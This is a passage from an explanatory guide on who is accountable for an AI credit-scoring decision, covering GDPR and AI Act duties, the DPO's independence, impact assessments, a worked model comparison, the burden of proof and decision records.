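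| Build and test the model | Data scientists (development team) | How the applicant's data led to 31% | The supplier's engineers explain this to the scoring manager |
| Use the score | Loan officer (implementer) | How they weighed the 31% against the rest of the file | The same, after training by the supplier |
| Monitor compliance | DPO and compliance team | What they checked and what they advised | Also whether evidence supports the supplier's assurances |
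| Answer the applicant | Designated contact | Why the lender refused this application | The same, without sending the applicant to the supplier |

The scoring manager's job is harder when the lender buys the model, because the people who know most about it work for another company. The lender still has to account for the score, and the ICO notes that an off-the-shelf product without built-in explainability may need a second model alongside it. Before the lender signs, the scoring manager could send the supplier 20 old applications and ask for the main reasons behind each score. If the supplier replies with a list of variable names that no loan officer understands, the head of lending learns of the problem while the lender can still decline to buy.

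### Why the DPO cannot own the decision

The DPO is a poor choice for the owner of the scoring decision in the first row of the table, even though they know the law. Article 39 of the GDPR requires the DPO to inform and advise the organisation, monitor its compliance, advise on DPIAs when asked and cooperate with the supervisory authority. The monitoring covers "the assignment of responsibilities", so a DPO who owned the scoring decision would have to review their own assignment. The Article 29 Working Party also stressed that the DPO is not personally responsible if the organisation fails to comply, according to Financier Worldwide's *New DPO guidelines adopted by EU body*.

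Article 38(3) bars the organisation from giving the DPO instructions about these tasks and from dismissing or penalising the DPO for performing them. By contrast, the organisation must be able to instruct and replace the owner of a decision. For example, a board must be able to tell the head of lending to change the cut-off, and to replace one who runs the system badly.

Article 38(6) allows the DPO to do other work if it does not create a conflict of interests. The Court of Justice interpreted this condition in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023). FC worked for the German company X-FAB and chaired its works council, which represents employees. From 2015 FC was also the DPO of X-FAB and several related companies. In December 2017 the companies removed FC as DPO at the request of Thuringia's data protection authority, and they repeated the dismissal in May 2018, when the GDPR began to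 apply. FC sued to keep the post and won in two courts. X-FAB then argued before the Federal Labour Court that the two posts were incompatible, and that court referred the question to the Court of Justice.

The Court of Justice held that a DPO may in principle have other duties, but not tasks that involve determining "the objectives and methods of processing personal data", because the DPO has to review those independently. National courts must decide case by case whether there is a conflict, taking into account the organisation's structure and policies. The Federal Labour Court ruled for X-FAB in June 2023, reasoning that the chair of a works council typically cannot also be the DPO because the council decides which employee data to request from the employer and how to use them.

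One of the lender's objectives is to score applicants to avoid bad loans, and its choice of model and cut-off is part of the method. A DPO therefore cannot be responsible for these choices, but could train loan officers or comment on a draft refusal letter. The DPO's role is less clear if the lender asks them to approve every new version of the model. The DPO is still advising if the head of lending can go ahead despite an objection, but comes close to determining the method if no version can go live without the DPO's signature.

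In September 2022, Berlin's data protection authority, the BlnBDI, fined a company €525,000 over such a conflict of interest (*Interessenkonflikt des betrieblichen Datenschutzbeauftragten*, 2022). The company had appointed as its DPO the managing director of two other companies in the same e-commerce group. Those two companies provided customer service and fulfilled orders on its behalf, so the DPO had to monitor processors that the same person ran. The authority issued a warning in 2021, found the conflict unchanged in 2022 and then imposed the fine, which was not yet final when announced. In setting the amount, the authority considered the group's turnover of hundreds of millions of euros and the deliberate delay of almost a year after the warning, but gave the company credit for cooperating and for ending the conflict during the proceedings.

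The Berlin fine is a poor guide to what other companies can expect. It made up 73% of the total amount the Berlin authority issued in fines in 2022, based on totals DataGuidance reported. The Austrian authority fined a diagnostic laboratory only €5,000 for making its managing director the DPO, according to Mondaq's *Austrian company fined for appointing MD as DPO*. The Berlin company's failure to act after the warning probably explains part of the difference.

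The UK came close to combining oversight and management in one post. The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill would have replaced the DPO with a "senior responsible individual", a member of senior management who would have had to delegate any task that created a conflict of interest. The bill lapsed before the 2024 general election, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 kept the DPO.

### What DPOs do in practice

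Twenty-five supervisory authorities examined in 2023 whether data protection officers (DPOs) could do their job. They received 17,490 completed questionnaires, 15,108 from organisations and 2,382 from DPOs, and published the results in January 2024 in the EDPB's *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers*.

Many DPOs had tasks that conflict with their role. On average across countries, 20.7% of respondents reported that the DPO's tasks included making decisions about processing, and 20.4% that they included responsibility for its lawfulness. Both are difficult to reconcile with *X-FAB*. In addition, 36.1% reported that the DPO drafted or carried out DPIAs. The EDPB accepts that a DPO can be heavily involved in drafting a DPIA, but the controller must carry it out, and the DPO must remain independent enough to criticise the result.

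Data protection officers (DPOs) were less well resourced in the public sector. The EDPB (2024) found that an average of 91% of respondents considered DPO resources sufficient in authorities' surveys of private organisations, but only 66% did in surveys of public bodies. Public-sector DPOs were also less likely to have a deputy (36.4% against 56.3%) or a budget (26.6% against 56.8%). In the median country, fewer than half of all DPOs worked in the role full-time.

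In the median country, 22.5% of respondents said that their organisation consulted its DPO on data protection issues all the time. Only 34.6% said that it always recorded its reasons for departing from the DPO's advice. If the lender's DPO had objected to the 25% cut-off and the lender had not recorded why it went ahead, it would struggle to show that anyone had considered the objection.

The real position may be worse, because most of the replies came from organisations describing themselves. While 60.7% of organisations said they followed their DPO's opinions "very well", only 47.3% of DPOs agreed, although the two groups came from partly different countries. The EDPB still called the results encouraging in its summary of the review, *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), because most respondents reported that DPOs had the necessary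 skills, clear tasks and sufficient means. The questionnaire did not cover organisation size or type of processing, so the results cannot show whether DPOs at companies that score people with AI are better or worse off.

More recent official work has mostly been guidance. *Role of the Data Protection Officers in EU institutions* (2025) sets out how the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions, interprets the position of their DPOs. A revision in February 2026 added a reference to an EDPS decision on dismissing DPOs. These institutions follow a separate regulation, so the guidance does not apply to a lender.

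### Overseers under the AI Act

From December 2027, the lender will also have to choose people to oversee the scoring system. Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires *deployers* of high-risk systems, the organisations that use them under their own authority, to assign human oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to enable its overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much, override it and stop it. This list helps clarify what competence and authority mean. For a loan officer, competence might mean noticing that an applicant with an income of €300 a month and a rent of €900 has probably made a typing error. Authority would mean being able to approve a loan at 31% without asking the scoring manager. An officer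 who loses part of a bonus with each override does not have that authority in practice.

Overseeing an AI system is a narrower task than being responsible for the decisions made with it. Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act does not require a single overseer, and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A lender could comply by training a team of loan officers to oversee the system and still have nobody with ultimate responsibility for the cut-off used to approve loans.

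### Whether to name one person

The case for naming one person starts from the difficulty Bovens described of finding whom to blame in a large organisation. The American political theorist Dennis Thompson had called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), and argued that it exists in principle as well as in practice. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Software errors, missing safety devices and poor testing all contributed, and they were the work of different people.

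The loan refusal has the same structure. The supplier's engineers selected the variables, the scoring manager accepted the test results, the head of lending set the cut-off and an officer clicked "confirm". Each can truthfully say that their own part was reasonable and that somebody else made the decision. If the lender has named an owner in advance, that person has to take up the complaint even when nobody acted unreasonably.

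Thompson rejected the view that responsibility simply falls on the highest official. He was also wary of leaders who announce that they take full responsibility, because this can end an inquiry before anyone learns who did what. He wanted to judge individuals by what they contributed and what they knew, so a lender that follows him needs every row of the table, not just the first.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, identified a different danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control over it. This protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators believed that a valve had closed because a light on the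 control panel had gone out, but that meant only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame still fell on the operators.

The usual advice is right that an organisation should match authority, information and resources to responsibility, but a lender can easily write this into a policy without changing anything. Suppose the lender makes a loan officer responsible for signing off 200 scores in a working day of seven and a half hours, which leaves 135 seconds for each score if the officer takes no breaks. The officer sees only the score and a one-page summary, and must spend ten minutes writing a justification to override the model. The supplier then updates the model, which starts to process seasonal workers' income incorrectly, and the officer signs 30 wrong refusals before anyone complains.

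The officer had formal authority to override, but each override took as much time as more than four other applications. Nobody had told the officer about the update, and the summary left out the income figures that would have revealed the error. The officer can fairly be held responsible for overlooking something visible on the page, but other people decided the workload, what the summary included and whether to warn the officer about the update.

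Giving the officer real control would cost money. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, one officer can complete 30 a day, so the lender needs seven officers for 200 applications. It could instead have officers read only the applications above the cut-off. If those are a fifth of the total, one officer would have about 11 minutes for each of the 40 applications a day, but the 160 approvals would then be solely automated decisions. A lender that won't pay for either option should not treat the officer's signature as taking responsibility for the decision.

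A better candidate is the person who can change the number 200. At this lender that is the head of consumer lending, who controls staffing and can suspend the model. Elish's objection applies here too, because the head of lending cannot supervise the supplier's engineers. But the head of lending can demand notice of every update, ask for test results and act when officers say they cannot keep up, and it is reasonable to hold the head of lending responsible for doing so.

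Under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, senior managers at banks and many other financial firms have written statements of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can take action against that manager for the breach only if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A lender's internal policy could apply the same test to the owner, who would then not be held responsible for every bad outcome.

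The officer would still be exposed to blame, because the head of lending has more influence over the internal investigation after a failure. A written record offers some protection if it shows who set the daily number of reviews, how long they expected each review to take and whether the officers objected. Without it, an investigator will find 30 wrong refusals, all signed by the officer.

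## Justifying design choices in writing

Suppose the applicant asks the head of consumer lending why the lender refused the loan. The answer "We put your risk of default at 31%, and our limit is 25%" is true, but it doesn't justify setting the limit at 25% or relying on such an estimate at all.

That answer is an *explanation*, which describes how a result came about. A *justification* gives reasons why the result, or a choice behind it, is acceptable. Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer, two computer scientists, drew this distinction in work discussed in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026). In their account, an explanation gives someone knowledge about the system, while a justification needs a standard from outside the system, such as a law or an ethical norm, against which people can judge the outcome.

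Tajouri and colleagues accept the distinction but not the need for an outside standard. They see a justification as an attempt to win the recipient's reasoned agreement. They concede that this allows a company to offer reasons that sound acceptable in place of its real ones. In their example, an employer rejects every applicant who lives outside an affluent neighbourhood and claims to be supporting the local economy. Henin and Le Métayer's version suits a written record better, because a DPO or regulator can check a reason against a named standard without asking whether anybody found it persuasive.

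A system can be fully transparent and still lack a justification. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that understanding why a decision is correct does more for fairness and for people's ability to contest the decision than access to how the algorithm works. For example, an applicant who knows the weight of every input still cannot argue against a cut-off without knowing the reasons for it.

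Tajouri and colleagues point out that the GDPR does not explicitly require anyone to justify decisions. But it does require many controllers to assess whether their processing is necessary and proportionate, which they cannot do by describing a model.

### Eight choices that need reasons

The lender's system depends on at least eight choices, and the applicant could reasonably object to any of them:

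| Choice | What the lender has to justify in the loan case |
|---|---|
| Using AI at all | Why a model is better than the lender's existing method |
| Input data | Why each item on the form bears on repayment |
| Target variable (what the model predicts) | Why "default" means, say, three missed payments and not one |
| Type of model | Why this model, given how well people can explain it |
| Cut-off | Why refusals start at 25% |
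| Fairness measure | Which errors the lender compares between groups |
| Explanation method | Why the reasons it produces match what the model does |
| Human involvement | Which applications an officer reads, and with what powers |

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, propose presenting an algorithm as a product built for a goal, together with a measure of how far it achieves that goal and evidence for the result. The cut-off shows how this works. If the lender's goal is to avoid loans that lose money on average, it should lend as long as the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. With a risk of default *p*, a gain *G* on a repaid loan and a loss *L* on a default, that means lending when

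(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*, or *p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

A cut-off of 25% is right only if a default costs three times what a repaid loan earns, for example, €4,000 against €1,333. If a repaid loan earned €2,000 instead, the cut-off would be 33% and the applicant would get the loan. The lender can therefore support its cut-off with figures from its own accounts, and someone else can check them.

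The choice of fairness measure is harder to settle with figures. A lender could aim to wrongly refuse the same share of creditworthy people in every group, or to have the same default rate among the people it approves in each group. If it applies one cut-off to everybody and the groups default at different rates, it will usually meet at most one of these aims. The ICO's *Explaining decisions made with artificial intelligence* (2022), a later edition of its guidance with The Alan Turing Institute, suggests that organisations show which formal definition of fairness they chose and why.

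### What the law requires on paper

Four provisions require organisations to work through design choices, and three of them require something in writing. Articles 25, 35 and 36 are in both the GDPR and the UK GDPR, while Article 27 of the AI Act applies only under EU law.

| Provision | Who must comply | When | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection by design and by default, GDPR Article 25 | Every controller | When choosing the means of processing, and throughout the processing | Measures that put the data protection principles into effect; no set document |
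| DPIA, GDPR Article 35 | A controller whose processing is likely to create a high risk | Before the processing starts | Description and purposes; necessity and proportionality; risks to people; measures against those risks |
| Prior consultation, GDPR Article 36 | A controller that cannot sufficiently reduce a high risk | Before the processing starts | The DPIA, with the purposes, means, safeguards and division of responsibilities |
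| Fundamental rights impact assessment, AI Act Article 27 | Public bodies and private providers of public services, for most high-risk systems; any deployer that assesses creditworthiness or prices life or health insurance | Before first use, from December 2027 | Six items, described below |

Article 25 requires the controller to take account of the state of the art, the cost, the nature of the processing and the risks to people. The lender may therefore reject an option because of its cost, if it weighs that cost against the harm the option would have prevented. By default, the lender may use only the data it needs for each purpose, so it must remove any input that adds nothing to the prediction, even if the supplier includes it as standard.

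Article 35 requires a DPIA for systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means when significant decisions are based on it. The word "solely" does not appear there, so the lender needs a DPIA even if an officer carefully reads every file. The lender must seek the DPO's advice and, where appropriate, the views of the people affected or their representatives. When a controller consults the supervisory authority under Article 36, the authority has eight weeks to give written advice if it thinks the plan would break the law, and can take six more weeks in complex cases.

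Article 27 of the AI Act requires the deployer to describe the process in which it will use the system, the period and frequency of use, the groups of people likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, and how humans will oversee the system. The deployer must also describe what it will do if those risks materialise, including its "arrangements for internal governance and complaint mechanisms". This turns part of the ICO's good practice into EU law for credit scoring, because the lender will have to write down who is in charge and where an applicant can complain, although Article 27 does not require the person who handles the complaint to understand the score.

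Where a DPIA already meets part of Article 27, the fundamental rights assessment only complements it, so the lender can keep both in a single file. In similar cases the lender can also rely on the supplier's existing assessment, but the supplier cannot assess a cut-off that the lender has yet to choose. The lender must also notify the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act, of the results of the fundamental rights assessment. The GDPR does not require this for an ordinary DPIA.

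### Six tasks and the reasons to record

These provisions state what an assessment must cover but not how to reach the decisions in it. The ICO's *Summary of the tasks to undertake* divides the work into six tasks, which organisations may overlap or repeat. Each leaves the lender with a choice to record:

1. *Select the explanations people will need.* The ICO suggests starting with the reasons for a decision and who is responsible for it, then adding others according to the setting and the impact. It advises organisations to document why they chose them, and to think about this before they start designing or buying a system.
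2. *Collect and prepare the data.* The lender records where the data came from, what was wrong with them and how it dealt with the gaps.
3. *Build or buy a system that can supply the explanations.* This covers the type of model and any tool for extracting reasons from it.
4. *Translate the output into reasons.* Most such models find correlations, so the lender decides which of them make sense as grounds for refusing credit.
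5. *Prepare the staff who use the output.* The lender records what loan officers learn about the model's limits and about relying on it too much or too little.
6. *Build and present the explanation.* According to the ICO's *Task 6*, an organisation can assemble this from what it documented during the first four tasks.

David Leslie and Morgan Briggs wrote a training workbook in 2021 to accompany the guidance from the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute. In its fictional case, an organisation identifies children at risk using logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. The model gives the Smith family's child a probability of 90.36%, above the 50% threshold, and a care worker uses this result and interviews to decide that the child should go into care.

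The workbook lists every weight, so anyone can reproduce the 90.36% figure. The parents say that two earlier referrals came from a neighbour with a grudge, and one parent's criminal record dates from a political demonstration two decades ago. If the organisation ignored the referrals, the same weights would give 54%. If it also ignored the criminal record, they would give 44%, which is below the threshold. The organisation can explain how it calculated the original figure, but it still needs a reason for counting unproven referrals and old convictions of any kind.

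The model's target variable counts a child as "at risk" if the authorities took the child into care within six months of a referral. The model therefore predicts what social workers will do rather than whether a child is in danger. If social workers removed children from poor families too readily in the past, the model would repeat that pattern, and its measured accuracy would be higher for doing so. An organisation that had to justify its target variable in writing might notice this problem before it looked at any test results.

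### A scorecard or boosted trees

Suppose the supplier offers the lender two models. One is a scorecard, which adds or subtracts a fixed number of points for each answer on the form. The other is a boosted-tree model, which combines hundreds of small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it. The lender compares them on 10,000 past applications, and each model approves the 8,000 applicants it ranks as safest. "Newcomers" are people who moved to the country within the past three years. The numbers are invented.

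| | Scorecard | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants who default | 500 | 460 |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 1,300 | 1,260 |
| Newcomers among them, out of 850 who would have repaid | 170 (20%) | 238 (28%) |
| Others among them, out of 7,950 who would have repaid | 1,130 (14%) | 1,022 (13%) |

The boosted trees are more accurate. At the same approval rate, they approve 40 fewer people who default and 40 more who repay. The lender loses €4,000 on each default and earns €1,333 on each repaid loan, so it gains about €213,000. But the boosted trees also wrongly refuse 68 more newcomers, while wrongly refusing 108 fewer other applicants.

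The two models also support different explanations. A scorecard of this kind works in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. The applicant's score might start at −2.00, with +0.65 for existing debts, +0.35 for less than a year in the current job, +0.30 for income and −0.10 for a clean payment record. The total is −0.80, which corresponds to a 31% probability of default. Without the 0.35, the total would be −1.15, or 24%. The lender can tell the applicant that at least a year in the job would have brought the risk below the cut-off, and anyone with the scorecard can check this by hand.

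To explain a decision made with the boosted trees, the lender would need an additional tool such as SHAP, which divides the difference between the model's average output and this applicant's output among the inputs. An input's share does not show what would happen if that input changed, because the effect of a short time in a job, for example, may depend on the applicant's debts. The lender would have to run the model again for every change an applicant asked about.

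The ICO's *Task 3* favours the scorecard. It counts combinations of many models as "black boxes" and holds that the standards for justifying credit decisions largely dictate the use of fully transparent systems. An organisation should choose a black box only if it has considered the risks, has the capacity to run the system responsibly and has tools that explain it well enough. This is guidance, so a lender could still defend the boosted trees, particularly if it could first correct the errors affecting newcomers. If it chose the scorecard, the entry might read:

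| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Choice | Scorecard, version 1, with a cut-off of 25% |
| Rejected option | The supplier's boosted-tree model |
| Reason | Boosted trees wrongly refuse 28% of creditworthy newcomers, against 20% for the scorecard, and officers cannot check their reasons by hand. We accept a cost of about €213,000 per 10,000 applications and 108 more wrongful refusals among other applicants. |
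| Owner | Head of consumer lending |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or earlier if the gap exceeds 60 defaults per 10,000 applications |

The last sentence of the reason matters most because an entry that only called the scorecard "more transparent" would omit the 108 people who bear part of the burden. The next head of lending would also be unable to tell whether the choice still made sense after the figures changed.

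The entry has weaknesses too. A real lender only knows whether the people it lent to repaid, so it has to estimate how other applicants would have behaved and should record its method. A gap of 40 defaults may also be partly chance, so it is worth repeating the test on another year's applications. The lender could keep running the boosted trees as a "challenger" model, to compare with the scorecard and find ways of improving it. The ICO found that some banks and insurers do this, and advises them to document it. If the staff who make decisions see the challenger's results, the organisation should explain the challenger to the same standard as the main model.

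### When reasons are hard to give

If a supplier discloses little about its model, the lender can still test it by scoring old applications, changing one answer at a time and comparing errors between groups. But the lender cannot discover whose data the supplier used for training or how the supplier defined default, so it could not give reasons for two of the eight choices. Writing that the supplier considers this confidential explains the empty entry but does not justify using the model. The lender can reject the product or use it only where errors do little harm. If it still wants to use the model to refuse applications and cannot show that it has reduced a high risk, it must first consult the supervisory authority.

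A lender that uses a general-purpose language model to summarise applications has to justify that choice, even though the model produces no score. If the summary omits that the applicant's low income was due to parental leave, an officer who reads nothing else may refuse the loan. The supplementary tools that divide a score among inputs are of little help with such omissions, so the lender has to rely on testing. It could have some officers decide 200 old applications from the full file, have others decide the same ones from the summary, and examine every case where the results differ. It also has to show that it needs the summary. If ten well-chosen boxes on the form would give the officer the same facts, the case for processing the whole file with a language model is weak.

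After monthly retraining, the lender's original justification covers a model that it no longer uses. The ICO expects a record of each update, what changed and how this affected the outputs, and Article 35 requires the controller to review its DPIA at least when the risk changes. Twelve full assessments a year would be excessive for small adjustments, so the lender could instead justify an update procedure with limits. A new version might go live without further assessment if it uses the same inputs, changes fewer than 1% of decisions on a fixed test set and does not widen the gap between groups. The lender would also need to compare each version with the one it originally justified. Otherwise twelve updates that each change 0.9% of decisions would all pass, although together they could change almost 11%.

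Article 35 requires a DPIA before the processing starts. If the lender launched without one, it must still write it because the risks to applicants continue, though doing so does not undo the breach. The DPIA should carry its true date and describe what the lender actually considered at the time. The lender will by then have signed the supplier's contract and trained its staff, so it will be tempted to claim that it rejected options nobody discussed. A late DPIA is most useful when the lender is still willing to change the system or switch it off.

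### The quality of impact assessments

Evidence about how well organisations write these assessments comes mostly from small studies. For *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries between February and April 2025. Organisations often improvised methods to suit their own processes instead of using established ones. Interviewees thought assessments neglected the interests of data subjects, and described few attempts to weigh one protection goal against another. A lender that works this way is unlikely to record that it accepted 108 wrongful refusals to avoid 68 others. Some interviewees favoured building the fundamental rights assessment on the DPIA, although there was concern about "assessment fatigue".

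Wairimu and colleagues recruited interviewees through professional networks and referrals, and asked them about their work but did not grade the documents they produced. The interviews can therefore identify weaknesses in DPIAs but not how common those weaknesses are.

In *Analysis and constructive criticism of the official data protection impact assessment*, Rehak, Kühne and Bock (2025) found "very significant weaknesses" in the DPIA for Germany's Covid-19 contact-tracing app, published on 15 June 2020, shortly before the app's release. One was that it barely considered the main source of danger in data protection, the organisation that processes the data. The app did not use AI to decide about people, but a lender that does would make the same mistake if its DPIA discussed hackers at length and its own wrongful refusals only briefly.

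The German document later improved immensely, according to Rehak and colleagues. Publishing it had at least made outside criticism possible. Since April 2023, Canadian federal institutions have had to publish their algorithmic impact assessment before they launch an automated decision system, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes. Publication does not guarantee quality, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of AI systems, cautions that the effect of impact assessments depends on how an institution carries them out and on its incentives. The GDPR does not require controllers to publish a DPIA, so the people best placed to spot a missing risk, such as newcomers whom the lender keeps refusing, will usually not see it.

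## Proving compliance: the burden of proof and the records that meet it

A DPIA documents what the lender planned to do. If the applicant challenges the refusal in court, the judge will also need to know what the lender did in this case, and the outcome may depend on which side has to prove it.

### Who has to prove what

The Court of Justice (CJEU) addressed the burden of proof in a case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency. In July 2019 the media revealed that intruders had entered the agency's computer system and published personal data from it, in an attack that affected more than six million people. One of them, called VB in the case, claimed 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared misuse of her data, blackmail or kidnapping. A court in Sofia dismissed the claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had failed to take security measures.

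In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023) (C-340/21), the CJEU held that the controller, not the person claiming damages, has to prove that its security measures were appropriate. The Court derived this from the wording of Articles 5(2), 24 and 32 of the GDPR, which in its view set out "a rule of general application" that also governs claims for damages. It added that the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if the people affected had to prove that the measures were inadequate.

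A controller does not automatically lose when something goes wrong. The hack alone did not prove that the agency's measures were inadequate, because the agency was entitled to present evidence that they were adequate. National courts must examine what the measures were, how the controller applied them and what effect they had in practice, so evidence of good intentions is not enough. National law determines which types of evidence count, but a court may not treat an expert's report as always necessary or automatically sufficient.

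A case note, *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), describes this as the first judgment specifically on the GDPR's security requirements, so applying it to a loan refusal needs an argument, and there is a strong one. Article 5(2) requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance with all the principles in Article 5(1), and security is only one of them. The Court had already held in *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21), five months earlier, that a controller must prove that it processed data lawfully, fairly and transparently.

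In *Russmedia* (C-492/23), the CJEU (2025) applied the accountability principle to an online marketplace that had carried a false advertisement presenting a woman as offering sexual services. Bird & Bird's *CJEU’s Russmedia decision* concludes that both the marketplace and the advertiser must be able to show that they published the data lawfully and that the data are accurate. UK courts do not have to follow *Russmedia* or *SCHUFA*.

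The lender would therefore have to prove that the figures it fed into the model were accurate and that it used them lawfully. If it claimed that an officer made the decision, it would probably have to prove that too, although *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* did not concern that question.

The applicant still has to prove any damage. In *Quirin Privatbank* (C-655/23), the CJEU allowed compensation for negative feelings in some circumstances but required concrete evidence of the feelings and their consequences, according to Arthur Cox's *A Summary of 2025’s Key CJEU Data Protection Judgments*.

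An applicant may ask the lender for a copy of their data to collect evidence, and the lender may suspect that the applicant only wants material for a claim. In *Brillen Rottler* (C-526/24), decided in March 2026, the Court accepted that even a first request can be abusive. E+H's *Access, Abuse, Damages* stresses that the threshold is high and that the controller must prove the abuse. The Digital Omnibus would let a controller refuse a request that it had reasonable grounds to believe was abusive. Arthur Cox's *Brillen Rottler* reports that the EDPB and the EDPS asked the legislators in February 2026 to reconsider this.

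| Point in dispute | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|
| The lender used accurate data and had a lawful basis | The lender |
| An exception allowed a solely automated refusal (EU) | The lender |
| An officer took a meaningful part in the decision | Probably the lender |
| The applicant's request for their data was abusive | The lender |
| The refusal caused the applicant damage | The applicant |
| The applicant would have defaulted | Nobody, under the GDPR |

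The last row shows a limit on what the applicant gains from the burden of proof. The GDPR requires accurate data and fair, lawful processing, but it does not require a lender's predictions to be correct. A 31% estimated risk of default implies that 69 out of 100 similar people would repay. Refusing someone who would have repaid therefore does not prove a breach of the GDPR, just as the hack in the Bulgarian case did not prove one.

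### Records about the system and records of each decision

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes records *about* a system, such as an organisation's design and testing records, from records *from* the system, which show how it actually worked. The lender needs both, because neither can replace the other.

Article 30 of the GDPR requires controllers to keep a written register of their processing. It must include the controller's contact details, the purposes, the categories of people and data, the categories of recipients and any transfers outside the EU. Where possible, it must also include the time limits for deletion and a general description of the security measures. Processors must keep a shorter register of the work they do for each controller. The supervisory authority can ask to see either register. Article 30 exempts some smaller organisations,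 but not for processing as risky as credit scoring.

One entry in the register can cover all 10,000 applications that the lender scores, so it contains nothing about the applicant's 31%. The other records have gaps of their own:

| Record | What it can show about the refusal | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Processing register | The lender had identified credit scoring as a purpose and listed the types of data | Anything about this applicant |
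| Test results | How often the model errs, and for which groups | Whether it erred here |
| Change log | Which version was running that day | What data that version received |
| Decision record | The inputs, model version, output, rule, human actions, reasons and notices for this application | Whether the model wrongly refuses newcomers more often than others |

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, proposed a method for choosing what to keep, which they call reviewability. They treat an automated decision as the product of a process that includes people and organisations as well as a model, and they divide that process into four stages. In the loan case, the lender could keep the following:

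- **Commissioning:** why it wanted a score, which products it compared and what the supplier promised.
- **Model building:** where the training data came from, how the supplier cleaned them and how each version performed in tests.
- **Decision-making:** what the model received and returned, what the officer did and what the lender told the applicant.
- **Investigation:** who examined a complaint or audited the system, what they found and what the lender changed as a result.

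A lender should record what happened at each stage, because practice may differ from the written procedure. A manual that requires officers to read every file does not prove that they did so on 11 November. The records should also be relevant, accurate, proportionate and understandable to the people who will review them, so a regulator's engineer and the applicant may need different versions of the same facts.

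### Audit trails and logs

Official texts on AI call for records from the system but leave much of their content open. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), recommends a system that can produce an audit trail showing the key points at which it reached its decision, or the factors it used at those points. If the system evaluated alternatives, the organisation should understand why the system did not select them. When someone asks for human review of a decision, the organisation should record how the reviewer carried it out.

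The draft uses "should" for all of this, so these are recommendations, and they cover only decisions that are solely automated and have significant effects. They are still a sensible model for a lender whose officers take part in refusals, because the lender may need to prove that the officers' involvement was meaningful, and an audit trail that stops at the score would not help it do so.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The article lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, so it lists none for credit scoring. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for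 at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Regulated financial institutions that deploy these systems keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law requires. These duties start in December 2027 for credit scoring.

A lender that deletes its logs after six months, the AI Act's minimum, could have no evidence left when an applicant sues in the ninth month. Because the GDPR places the burden of proof on the lender, it has a reason to keep some evidence for longer.

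### What makes a decision record sufficient

In *Record Sufficiency* (2026), Amadeus Brandes, an independent researcher in Germany, tries to specify the format of individual records, which reviewability leaves open. Brandes starts from four things that readers may want to do with the record of a decision: *explain* the outcome, *bound* it (see what they may and may not rely on it for), *re-derive* it, and *challenge* it. A record is sufficient if someone who has only the record and the items it cites can do all four, and if what it states about the decision is true. If part of the decision cannot be repeated, the record need only state which part and why.

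Brandes derives ten questions from these uses by imagining a record that answers nine of them and asking what its reader could no longer do. Without the question about limits, for example, someone might take a refused loan as proof of dishonesty. The paper also separates four properties that people easily confuse:

- **Conformance:** the record has the required structure, its fields contain something, and its parts agree with each other. A computer program can check this.
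- **Adequacy:** the answers are specific enough for the four uses. "Refused in line with our lending policy" fills a field but gives an applicant nothing to challenge. Only a reader can judge this.
- **Fidelity:** the record is true. Checking this requires evidence from outside the record.
- **Merits:** the decision was right. A sufficient record can document a wrong decision, and then it helps someone find the mistake.

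Many organisations would start with conformance because it is easy to check. Brandes tested how much one such check, schema validation, can detect. Schema validation compares a file with a schema, which is a formal description of the fields the file must contain. Brandes wrote three synthetic records and made 164 copies of them, each with one defect. The records were about a label in a dataset, the release of an image and a change in a register of clinical trials.

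| Defect | Copies | Copies that schema validation rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A required section is missing | 51 | 51 |
| An answer is empty | 60 | 0 |
| A field required for this type of decision is missing | 23 | 0 |
| Two parts do not fit together, such as a rule citing evidence that the record does not list | 30 | 0 |

The schema even accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were empty. Three further checks caught the remaining defects, but Brandes had written them to catch those defects. In the more informative test, Brandes falsified a record of a split decision to look unanimous. It passed all four checks, and nothing in it would have alerted a careful reader.

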